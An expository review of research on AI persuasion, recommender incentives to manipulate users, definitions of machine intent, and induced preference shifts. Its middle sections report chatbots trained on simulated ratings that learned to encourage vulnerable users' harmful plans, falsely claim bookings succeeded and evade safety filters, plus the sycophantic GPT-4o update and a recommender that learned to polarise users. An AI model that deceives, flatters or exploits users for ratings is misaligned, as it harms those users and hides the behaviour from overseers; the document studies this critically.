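The studies personalise on different kinds of information. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 demographic and political details about readers and found that its tailored messages had no advantage over its best untargeted one. Teeny and Matz objected that psychological traits would work better than simple demographics and should have been tested instead. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg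 and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information. They conceded that GPT-4 had not personalised its messages very much. The 2025 experiments partly address the objection, because a person's own explanation of their view is richer than a list of demographics, and personalising with it still added less than a point. However, none of those experiments tailored arguments to measured personality.

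The result of a comparison depends as much on the generic message as on the personalised one. Hackenburg and Margetts compared targeted messages with the strongest general argument GPT-4 could write. For their generic message, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for "a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", which a personalised ad can more easily outperform. Length may also matter, because a model that can make 25 claims depends less on picking the one that will work. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it had to choose its points carefully. They found no difference in style between its personalised and unpersonalised arguments, and suspect that the profile changed which issues it raised.

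A model can form a profile from the conversation itself, so the "unpersonalised" models in the large political experiments may have had profiles too. If so, the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of supplying extra information in advance, and the benefit of adapting to the person could be higher. It is hard to say how much higher, because findings on dialogue conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation clearly more persuasive than a single message, whereas *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no evidence that either dialogue or targeting beats one generic message.

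People's ratings of a message are easier to change than their opinions or spending. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found an advantage for political adverts that matched readers' openness to experience, but they measured it by how persuasive readers judged the adverts to be. In a preregistered study of 320 people, Matz and colleagues found that participants rated matched messages as more effective, but did not detect a greater willingness to pay. In the charitable giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

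On this evidence, tailoring a strong political argument to a few facts about a person probably makes it little more persuasive. Tailoring may help more with a short advert for something that people want for different reasons, such as a holiday. Even that claim is weaker than the one the 81.2% figure seems to support.

### Months of memory

In these trials, the persuader had only a handful of demographic facts, one personality trait or a paragraph about a single opinion, and used this information within minutes. An assistant with memory could have a record of which arguments had worked on a user before, and the user might trust it after months of useful help. None of the trials tested a model with that kind of history, so they do not show that the effect of such a history would be small.

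Simulations cannot settle whether a profile makes influence on people stronger. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 group discussions in which language models played the people. A description of the user made the simulated assistant more influential when it was told to agree or disagree with the user, but not when it was neutral. They also cite 2026 work in which memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in how often models agreed with users. Agreeing with users is different from steering them towards an outcome chosen in advance, although it could make them more willing to listen later.

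Longer memory might also make persuasion less effective. Assistants keep notes even after later messages contradict them, and the donation trial suggests that people respond badly to a message meant for somebody else. A woman who has paid off her debts may simply be annoyed by an assistant that still treats her as short of money.

The trials also didn't test the method in the savings case, where the operator uses the profile to choose its timing. The debates and political conversations weren't timed to the participant's state of mind. Testing whether a loan offer works better on someone who is worried and awake at one in the morning would mean deliberately making such offers to some people in that state. An ethics committee might well refuse to allow this, although an operator that optimises for sign-ups may already be running such tests on its users.

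## How training can reward steering that nobody intended

In variant D of the savings case, training moved the loan offers to one in the morning because they earned more reward at that hour, although nobody at the operator had chosen that time. Before training a system, designers can draw a diagram of what affects what and use it to look for such incentives to influence users.

### Causal influence diagrams

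Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a choice that the system makes, such as which post to show.
- A structure node is some other variable in the situation, such as the user's opinions.
- A utility node is what the training rewards, such as clicks.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has the information from the first node when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

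An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something as a means of getting reward. The diagram allows such an incentive for exactly those variables that lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility node. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. The recommender might therefore get more clicks by changing the user's opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

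Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total reward and o is what the system observes before choosing. U(X_d) is the reward if X took the value it would have had under decision d, and d had no other effect. In the example, this means still showing the original post, but giving the user the opinions they would have had after seeing a different post, and checking whether the expected number of clicks changes.

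A missing path in the diagram rules the incentive out, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it would be. A designer who forgets an arrow may also miss an incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the obvious diagram of a recommender leaves out the user's interests, which the system can't observe. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for interests and, since reading can change them, an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests. This arrow completes a path from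 the recommendation, through those interests and later clicks, to the reward.

### A two-day example

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item a day. Item A earns 0.6 units of engagement each day and leaves the user unchanged. Item B earns 0.5 today but shifts the user's taste, so that it earns 0.9 tomorrow. If w is the weight that the training gives to tomorrow, the totals are:

A: 0.6 + 0.6w

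B: 0.5 + 0.9w

A system that optimises for one day picks A. One that optimises for two days picks B whenever 0.3w is greater than 0.1, or w is greater than one third. If both days count equally, B scores 1.4 and A scores 1.2.

The operator based the reward on engagement over two days, not on taste, but changing the user's taste happened to be a good way to increase engagement. The user may welcome the change, since the engagement numbers would be the same for someone who needs to hear a little jazz before enjoying it.

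Optimising for one day doesn't guarantee that the user's taste stays the same. If B earned 0.7 today, the one-day system would pick it too, and the user's taste would shift in the same way, even though the system would have no incentive to cause the shift.

### From incentive to behaviour

A system may have an incentive to manipulate users and never act on it. The two-day recommender can't learn that B leads to more reward until it tries B and observes the result the next day. Other reasons Carroll and colleagues mention are insufficient training, a model with too little capacity, and training that settles on a decent strategy instead of the best one. Conversely, a language model can manipulate people without an incentive to, because it learned to imitate manipulative writing on the internet.

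Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would act on the incentive. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. In each run, the recommender showed a simulated user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and received reward for clicks. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after being shown articles from the opposing side.

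For about the first quarter of the run, the recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this strategy on the centrist user. A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with the most successful source, performed about as well. Yet training converged on the polarising strategy each time the researchers repeated it.

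The researchers assumed the polarising effect, so the simulation is not evidence that real readers would react this way. It does show that ordinary training can find a strategy nobody described to the system, even one whose middle stage lowers reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' interests. This definition doesn't depend on what the system was trying to do.

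### Definitions of machine intent

Many people will still want to know whether the recommender polarised its users on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intent for an agent that has beliefs about what its actions cause and assigns a utility to each outcome. Leaving out some technical conditions, there are three definitions:

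- An agent intends an action if it performs the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to be better.
- It intends to affect a variable if some alternative would have been at least as good, had the variable been certain to take the value that the chosen action gives it.
- It intends a particular outcome if it also considers that outcome possible and likes it at least as much as any other possible value of the variable.

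The last definition deals with a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

The two-day system with equal weights picks B today for a total of 1.4. If the user's taste were going to shift anyway, the system would do better by showing A today and B tomorrow, for 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so by this definition it picked B in order to affect the user's taste. The one-day system that picked B for its 0.7 would still pick B if the taste were fixed, so the shift is a side effect.

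Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) starts from criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise its basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and hits still intended to kill. Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

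The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money may not care whether the passengers die, but obliquely intends their deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's counterfactual account of intent. The category matters for software because, as Ashton argues, algorithms are more likely to do harm as a side effect than as a goal.

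Under the four conditions, the optimiser in variant D could perhaps intend the woman's sign-up. It could not intend to exploit her anxiety, because it has only her login times and can't observe that she is anxious.

Both approaches are hard to apply to neural networks because they require knowing the system's beliefs and utility function. An optimiser might store only an expected reward for each hour, which is hardly a belief about what happens to the customer. A language model may have something like beliefs, but they are spread across billions of internal numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Its utility function is no easier to find, because the network may simply have learned habits that earned reward in training. Ashton quotes a judge telling a jury that they can't take the top off a man's head to see his intent. Researchers can look inside a neural network, but they can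 learn its intent this way only if they can interpret what they see.

A behavioural test avoids some of these problems. Carroll and colleagues describe work by Kenton and colleagues in which an agent is, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. One could retrain the optimiser in D on simulated customers who are equally likely to sign up at any hour. If the offers no longer bunched up at night, the original timing depended on its effect on sign-ups. That would show that the training responded to the effect, but not that the finished system plans anything.

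### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated unintended steering in language models. They trained chatbots to earn good ratings from users, as a company might with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Other language models played the users.

There were four settings:

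| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft | To encourage users who would reward encouragement |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, stall or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
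| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and the conversations lasted one or two turns. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. After each batch of conversations, the simulated users rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, to make replies like the first group more likely and those like the second less likely. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

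When every simulated user was open to manipulation, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of selling medication from work, the chatbot called this a clever plan and advised her to watch the inventory. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

Few real users would reward a therapist for this, so the researchers made most of the therapy users resistant. Each user came with memory notes, which mentioned traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot for vulnerable users and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most reward, because the chatbot would have lost good ratings from the other 98% if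 it had encouraged everyone.

The notes made this easier than it would be in real life, where personality is hard to infer from conversation. But the chatbot still learned to target vulnerable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and resistant users, the notes differed only in suggesting that the vulnerable users liked red and the resistant ones liked blue, and the chatbot targeted those who liked red. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with resistant ones.

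The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. One simulated user was three days clean from methamphetamine and thinking of using it again to get through his shifts. When the notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, it planned to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy" and told him to take a small hit. It challenged the idea when the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction. Usually, the written reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. The written reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because the researchers used a very insistent prompt to draw it out, and it may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

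### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful. It did score better on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in one version they used the vetoed replies as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed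 bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful, even though its input included the hidden error and its instructions were to look for concealment.

Existing tests for flattery and offensive language often showed little change after training. For the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, they showed no difference from the original model. An average over ordinary prompts will easily miss behaviour that only a few people see.

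The researchers chose the 2% figure themselves, so it doesn't estimate how many real people are vulnerable. They also wrote the instructions that made those simulated users reward bad advice. They made every booking fail and gave users who took harmful actions a good experience afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic. Real ratings are sparser and noisier than a score for every reply, so a company's model might need far more data to learn the same pattern. The researchers reply that the experiment only has to be realistic for a small minority. This fairly defends the claim that targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

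Testing this on real people would mean letting a chatbot learn to exploit them. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human judgments made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. Users reveal much more about themselves to a chatbot than those evaluators did, and an assistant with memory can carry that information from one conversation to the next. If a company also trained on users' ratings, it would recreate the main conditions of Williams and colleagues' experiment.

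### The GPT-4o update

A much larger case, involving real users, followed in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

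The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

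This case supports the general worry about training on ratings, because a company used real ratings and got a model it hadn't intended. It is weaker evidence for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The flattery was so widespread that people noticed within days, whereas a model that misled only one user in fifty could have gone undetected for much longer. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

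### Removing or hiding the incentive

Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A designer can remove an incentive by restricting what the system can do or by penalising influence. For example, the savings operator could allow loan offers only when a customer asks about borrowing, though it would lose some commissions. Penalising influence requires a way to measure it and would also discourage welcome influence, such as teaching maths.

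A designer can hide an incentive by making the system calculate as if its outputs had no effect on some part of the user, such as her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict which posts the user would click on if she saw each one on its own, then rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender would then get no reward for changing her opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the recommender will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model from her behaviour could bring back the incentive to change her.

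Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer first marks part of the situation, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The system then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, so an action gets no credit for effects it has by changing that part.

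In the two-day example, the designer could mark taste as delicate and hold it at today's value. B would then count as 0.5 tomorrow instead of 0.9:

A: 0.6 + 0.6w

B: 0.5 + 0.5w

A now wins at any weight. The designer didn't have to decide which tastes are good, or penalise the system for changing them.

A path-specific objective does not stop a system from responding to changes it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective won't move the person to get the larger reward, so it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, however, it takes the short path and doesn't help them out of the river.

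Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in their preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. As with the item that earned 0.7 on the first day, the problem is that a system can change people without gaining anything from the change. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. Nobody knows how to prove this for a person's beliefs. If the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise him, the method will not protect him.

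The designer also needs a correct causal diagram and some way to observe states such as beliefs or moods. The system must estimate how the user would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effects the method needs, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

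Path-specific objectives would probably have done little to correct the therapy chatbot, because its vulnerable users were already disposed to reward encouragement and it didn't need to change them. These objectives might help with the action-advice chatbot, which got better ratings by nudging users to act. If the designer marked the decision to act as delicate, training would no longer reward that nudging.

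Variant D is more like the therapy case, because the woman's anxiety affects when she logs in, and the optimiser responds to that time without making her anxious. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, which means that every optimal policy depends on the variable. Treating her anxiety as delicate would not move the offer away from one in the morning. If the loans made her more anxious, and her anxiety led to more loans, a system with a long enough horizon would also have an incentive to control her anxiety. Treating her anxiety as delicate could remove that incentive, but not the response incentive.

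The remedy for a response incentive is to withhold the information. In a university admissions example, Everitt and colleagues stop a grade predictor from responding indirectly to race by taking away its access to the applicant's school. The savings operator could likewise withhold login times from the system that chooses the offers. But it would also have to withhold anything else that reveals when she is worried, including her messages about the rent, which the assistant needs to answer her questions.

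## When a system changes what a user wants

The savings assistant could respond to the woman's anxiety and also change what she wants. It is hard to tell whether such a change has happened, and harder to say when it is legitimate.

### What counts as a preference change

The woman's preference has changed if she used to prefer avoiding new debt to taking a loan at this rate, and now prefers the loan, while knowing the same facts and choosing from the same options.

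A user signing up for a loan doesn't show that the app changed what she wants. She may have learned that the loan would replace card debt with a higher interest rate, in which case she still wants to pay as little interest as possible. She may tap Accept out of habit every month and regret it whenever she thinks about it. Or the app may have moved its budgeting tools to another screen, so that she sees only the loan offer.

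*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix that varied only what people saw. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users got extra recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some of their usual ones. If a group watched more of its category, that could be because the titles were easier to find.

Researchers often use the word "preference" loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that it sometimes covers beliefs and moods as well as rankings of options. A study that reports a preference shift may therefore have measured a temporary change in mood.

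### Learning from behaviour that the system has shaped

A recommender learns from clicks that its earlier recommendations helped produce. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argue that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system that learns people's preferences also changes them. This claim is probably too strong, since some tastes hardly change. But if a system can change preferences at all, its operator can't treat clicks as a neutral measurement of them.

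Suppose a user clicks on 20% of the political posts she sees in January and 35% in June, and that the system has shown her more of them each month. The system may have made her more interested in politics, it may have got better at finding the political posts she always liked, or an election may have started. The log would look the same in all three cases, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't help, because every new click is also a response to something the system chose. To tell the cases apart, the operator would need to show her some posts chosen at random, or ask her.

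Clicks can be misleading about what users want even when their preferences haven't changed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking and found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Asking users what they want has problems too, because their answers depend partly on how the question is worded.

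### The baseline problem

People's preferences also change without any help from a recommender. Suppose a user's interest in a topic rises from 20% to 35% over six months with a recommender, and would have risen to 30% without it. The induced preference shift is the difference between the two changes:

(35 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 5 points

Comparing her only with her starting point would attribute all 15 points to the recommender. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it would also treat every change as suspect, including what a reader learns from a news recommender. The same comparison can also miss an influence. If the recommender had kept her interest at 20% when it would otherwise have reached 30%, she would seem not to have changed, but the induced shift would be −10 points.

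Nobody can observe how the same person's preferences would develop both with and without the system's influence. A randomised experiment can estimate the average difference between two groups, but an average difference of 5 points could mean that half the users moved up by 20 and the other half moved down by 10.

The phrase "without the recommender" is also ambiguous. She might have had no app, a chronological feed, or a rival's recommender, and each would give a different number. If all her friends use the app, she may pick up their interests even without using it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. It proposes limiting both the total divergence from a baseline and the shift at any single step. Both limits seem necessary, because limiting only the size of each step would still allow a large total change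 over many steps.

### Estimating and penalising induced shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before it is released. They train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model can predict choices only by first estimating the user's current preferences, which a fixed formula then converts into a prediction of what the user will pick from a list. To test a new recommender, they have it show a list to a user simulated by this model, sample a choice, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

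They then compare the resulting preferences with a "safe" course of preferences:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and sₜ is the safe preferences at the same step. All three are lists of numbers, and multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone who has them. E is the expected value. Suppose an article on the topic is worth 0.35 to the user after six months with the recommender, and would have been worth 0.30 otherwise. The article adds 0.05 to D, and ten like it add 0.5. D is negative when the items would have suited the safe preferences better, so it isn't strictly a distance.

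The researchers used two safe courses. One holds the user's initial preferences fixed, and the other is how her preferences would develop if she saw random recommendations. Subtracting a weighted D for each from engagement gives, after rescaling, a new training objective:

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·nₜ)]

Here u₀ is the user's initial preferences, nₜ is her preferences under random recommendations, and a and b are weights, both set to 1 in the experiments. The recommender now gets a higher reward for items that the user would also have valued if it had not changed her preferences.

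The table shows the average value of the chosen items to 1,000 simulated users, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises one step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

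Without the penalty, the long-term recommender gave users what they now wanted, but its value was negative when judged by their original preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by nearly 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company might disagree. The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, since the training directly rewarded those measures. The more encouraging result is that the penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of the users, which is the best a real operator would have.

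These users were simple, with preferences represented as directions on a circle. The researchers made users more predictable when their preferences pointed in certain directions, so that a long-term recommender would gain by pushing them there. The results therefore don't show how much real recommenders shift people's preferences. The method also needs the correct formula for how preferences lead to choices, although it still worked with a moderately wrong one.

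The method depends heavily on the choice of safe course. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. They use random recommendations as a stand-in, but these aren't neutral, because a random feed drawn from a catalogue of mostly celebrity gossip will also be mostly gossip. The method also penalises welcome changes. Ashton and Franklin object that no causal analysis can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without finding out what the user thinks of them.

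### When the standard of judgment can itself change

*Choosing for changing selves I* gives an everyday version of the problem. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect parenthood to change their values. Should they decide by their current values or the ones they would have as a parent?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of AI systems that can change what users want. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. In this model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change, so the person can judge the same event good in one state of mind and bad in another.

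In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

This looks like manipulation, but the same numbers could describe a tutor who makes a reluctant pupil practise the violin until she loves it. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can change our judgment even when the mathematics stays the same. A standard for legitimate change therefore has to include something besides the numbers, and the obvious candidate is somebody's approval.

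### Approval by the earlier self

A change might be legitimate if the person would have approved of it beforehand. This standard protects Bob, but it can also hold people to the preferences they started with. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would act to keep him one. Charlie, another of the paper's examples, talks to a therapy chatbot and initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

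A user's earlier approval of a change isn't enough to justify it either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him for the rest of his life, against his later wishes.

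### Approval by the later self

If a user's later self decides whether a change in what they want was acceptable, a system can justify almost any influence by making it thorough enough. For example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely glad, so by her later judgment the assistant did nothing wrong. One argument for relying on that judgment is that people often understand a change better after living through it.

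Gradual influence makes this worse. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. Imagine a man who has never gambled and would refuse to bet every night. An app invites him to predict football scores for points, then gives him a free bet, then suggests small stakes. He enjoys each step and agrees to the next. A year later he bets every night, has dropped his other hobbies, and says that betting makes him feel alive and that he wouldn't go back.

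Once he is addicted to gambling, the man approves of the addiction. He also approved at each step along the way, so requiring his approval just before each change wouldn't help. He would have refused only before he had ever gambled, but nobody asked him then about how the whole year would change him.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin propose consulting meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that gave him a taste for them would be helping him. The proposal also handles Alice's case correctly if she still wishes she didn't want fast food.

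People can also have preferences about how they change. Someone might be happy to become a keen runner through a friend's encouragement but not through an app that exploits their insecurity. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, though the others would not necessarily welcome it. Those who opposed it often did so because they wanted to make their own decisions.

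A recommender could warn users about the likely effect of an item, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct mistakes. For example, a user whose viewing history suggested a love of 1970s musicals could indicate that the interest was temporary.

Ashton and Franklin claim that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. They also admit that the proposal's main weakness is that a system could change the meta-preferences first. The betting app could spend a few months showing the man stories about people who live boldly and take risks. Once he wanted to be that sort of person, he would also want to want to bet. Asking about still higher-level preferences wouldn't solve the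 problem, because the app could change those too.

If we judge changes by a user's meta-preferences, we may also reject good ones. A woman raised to believe that novels are sinful may wish she didn't enjoy them. If an app helps her enjoy novels more, and she later drops the belief, it's not obvious that the app wronged her by going against her earlier wish. Theories about which desires are authentically a person's own are meant to explain such cases.

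### Doing only what every self would accept

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system that can change its user. These included satisfying the user's earlier preferences, their later preferences, the preferences they would have developed without the system, or a single set of preferences that the designer considers correct. Each objective either rewarded influence that seems undesirable or was too cautious to be useful in many settings.

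The most cautious rule permits an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as inaction. This rules out both converting Bob and the violin tutor, because the numbers are the same in the two cases. If no action passes, the researchers suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

Another approach looks at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should take account of some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing how they happened. A change that follows careful deliberation would normally count. This approach seems more promising than asking for approval, because the trouble with the betting app is largely how it led the man on. But a click log doesn't record whether someone deliberated. Blocking every doubtful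 change isn't safe either, since *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems must also avoid preventing legitimate changes in people's values.

### Experiments on real feeds

Several recent field experiments changed what people saw on social media and measured their attitudes. Each had a control group, which shows how attitudes would have developed without the change.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Moving these posts down the feed made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15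 to 4.06). Adding more of them made people 2.48 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it couldn't detect a lasting change. Anger and sadness had also shifted by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but those effects were no longer detectable in the final survey.

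Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which favoured material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Overall, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

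Stray and colleagues call these changes sustainable because a platform could run the new rankings indefinitely. However, participants answered the final survey while the new rankings were still running, so it could not measure whether the changes would remain after the feed went back to normal.

The best evidence of persistence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points more likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. Policy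 priorities are closer to a preference, in the sense of a ranking of options, than warmth towards a party is.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the effect of first exposure persists, partly because people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep following them afterwards. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

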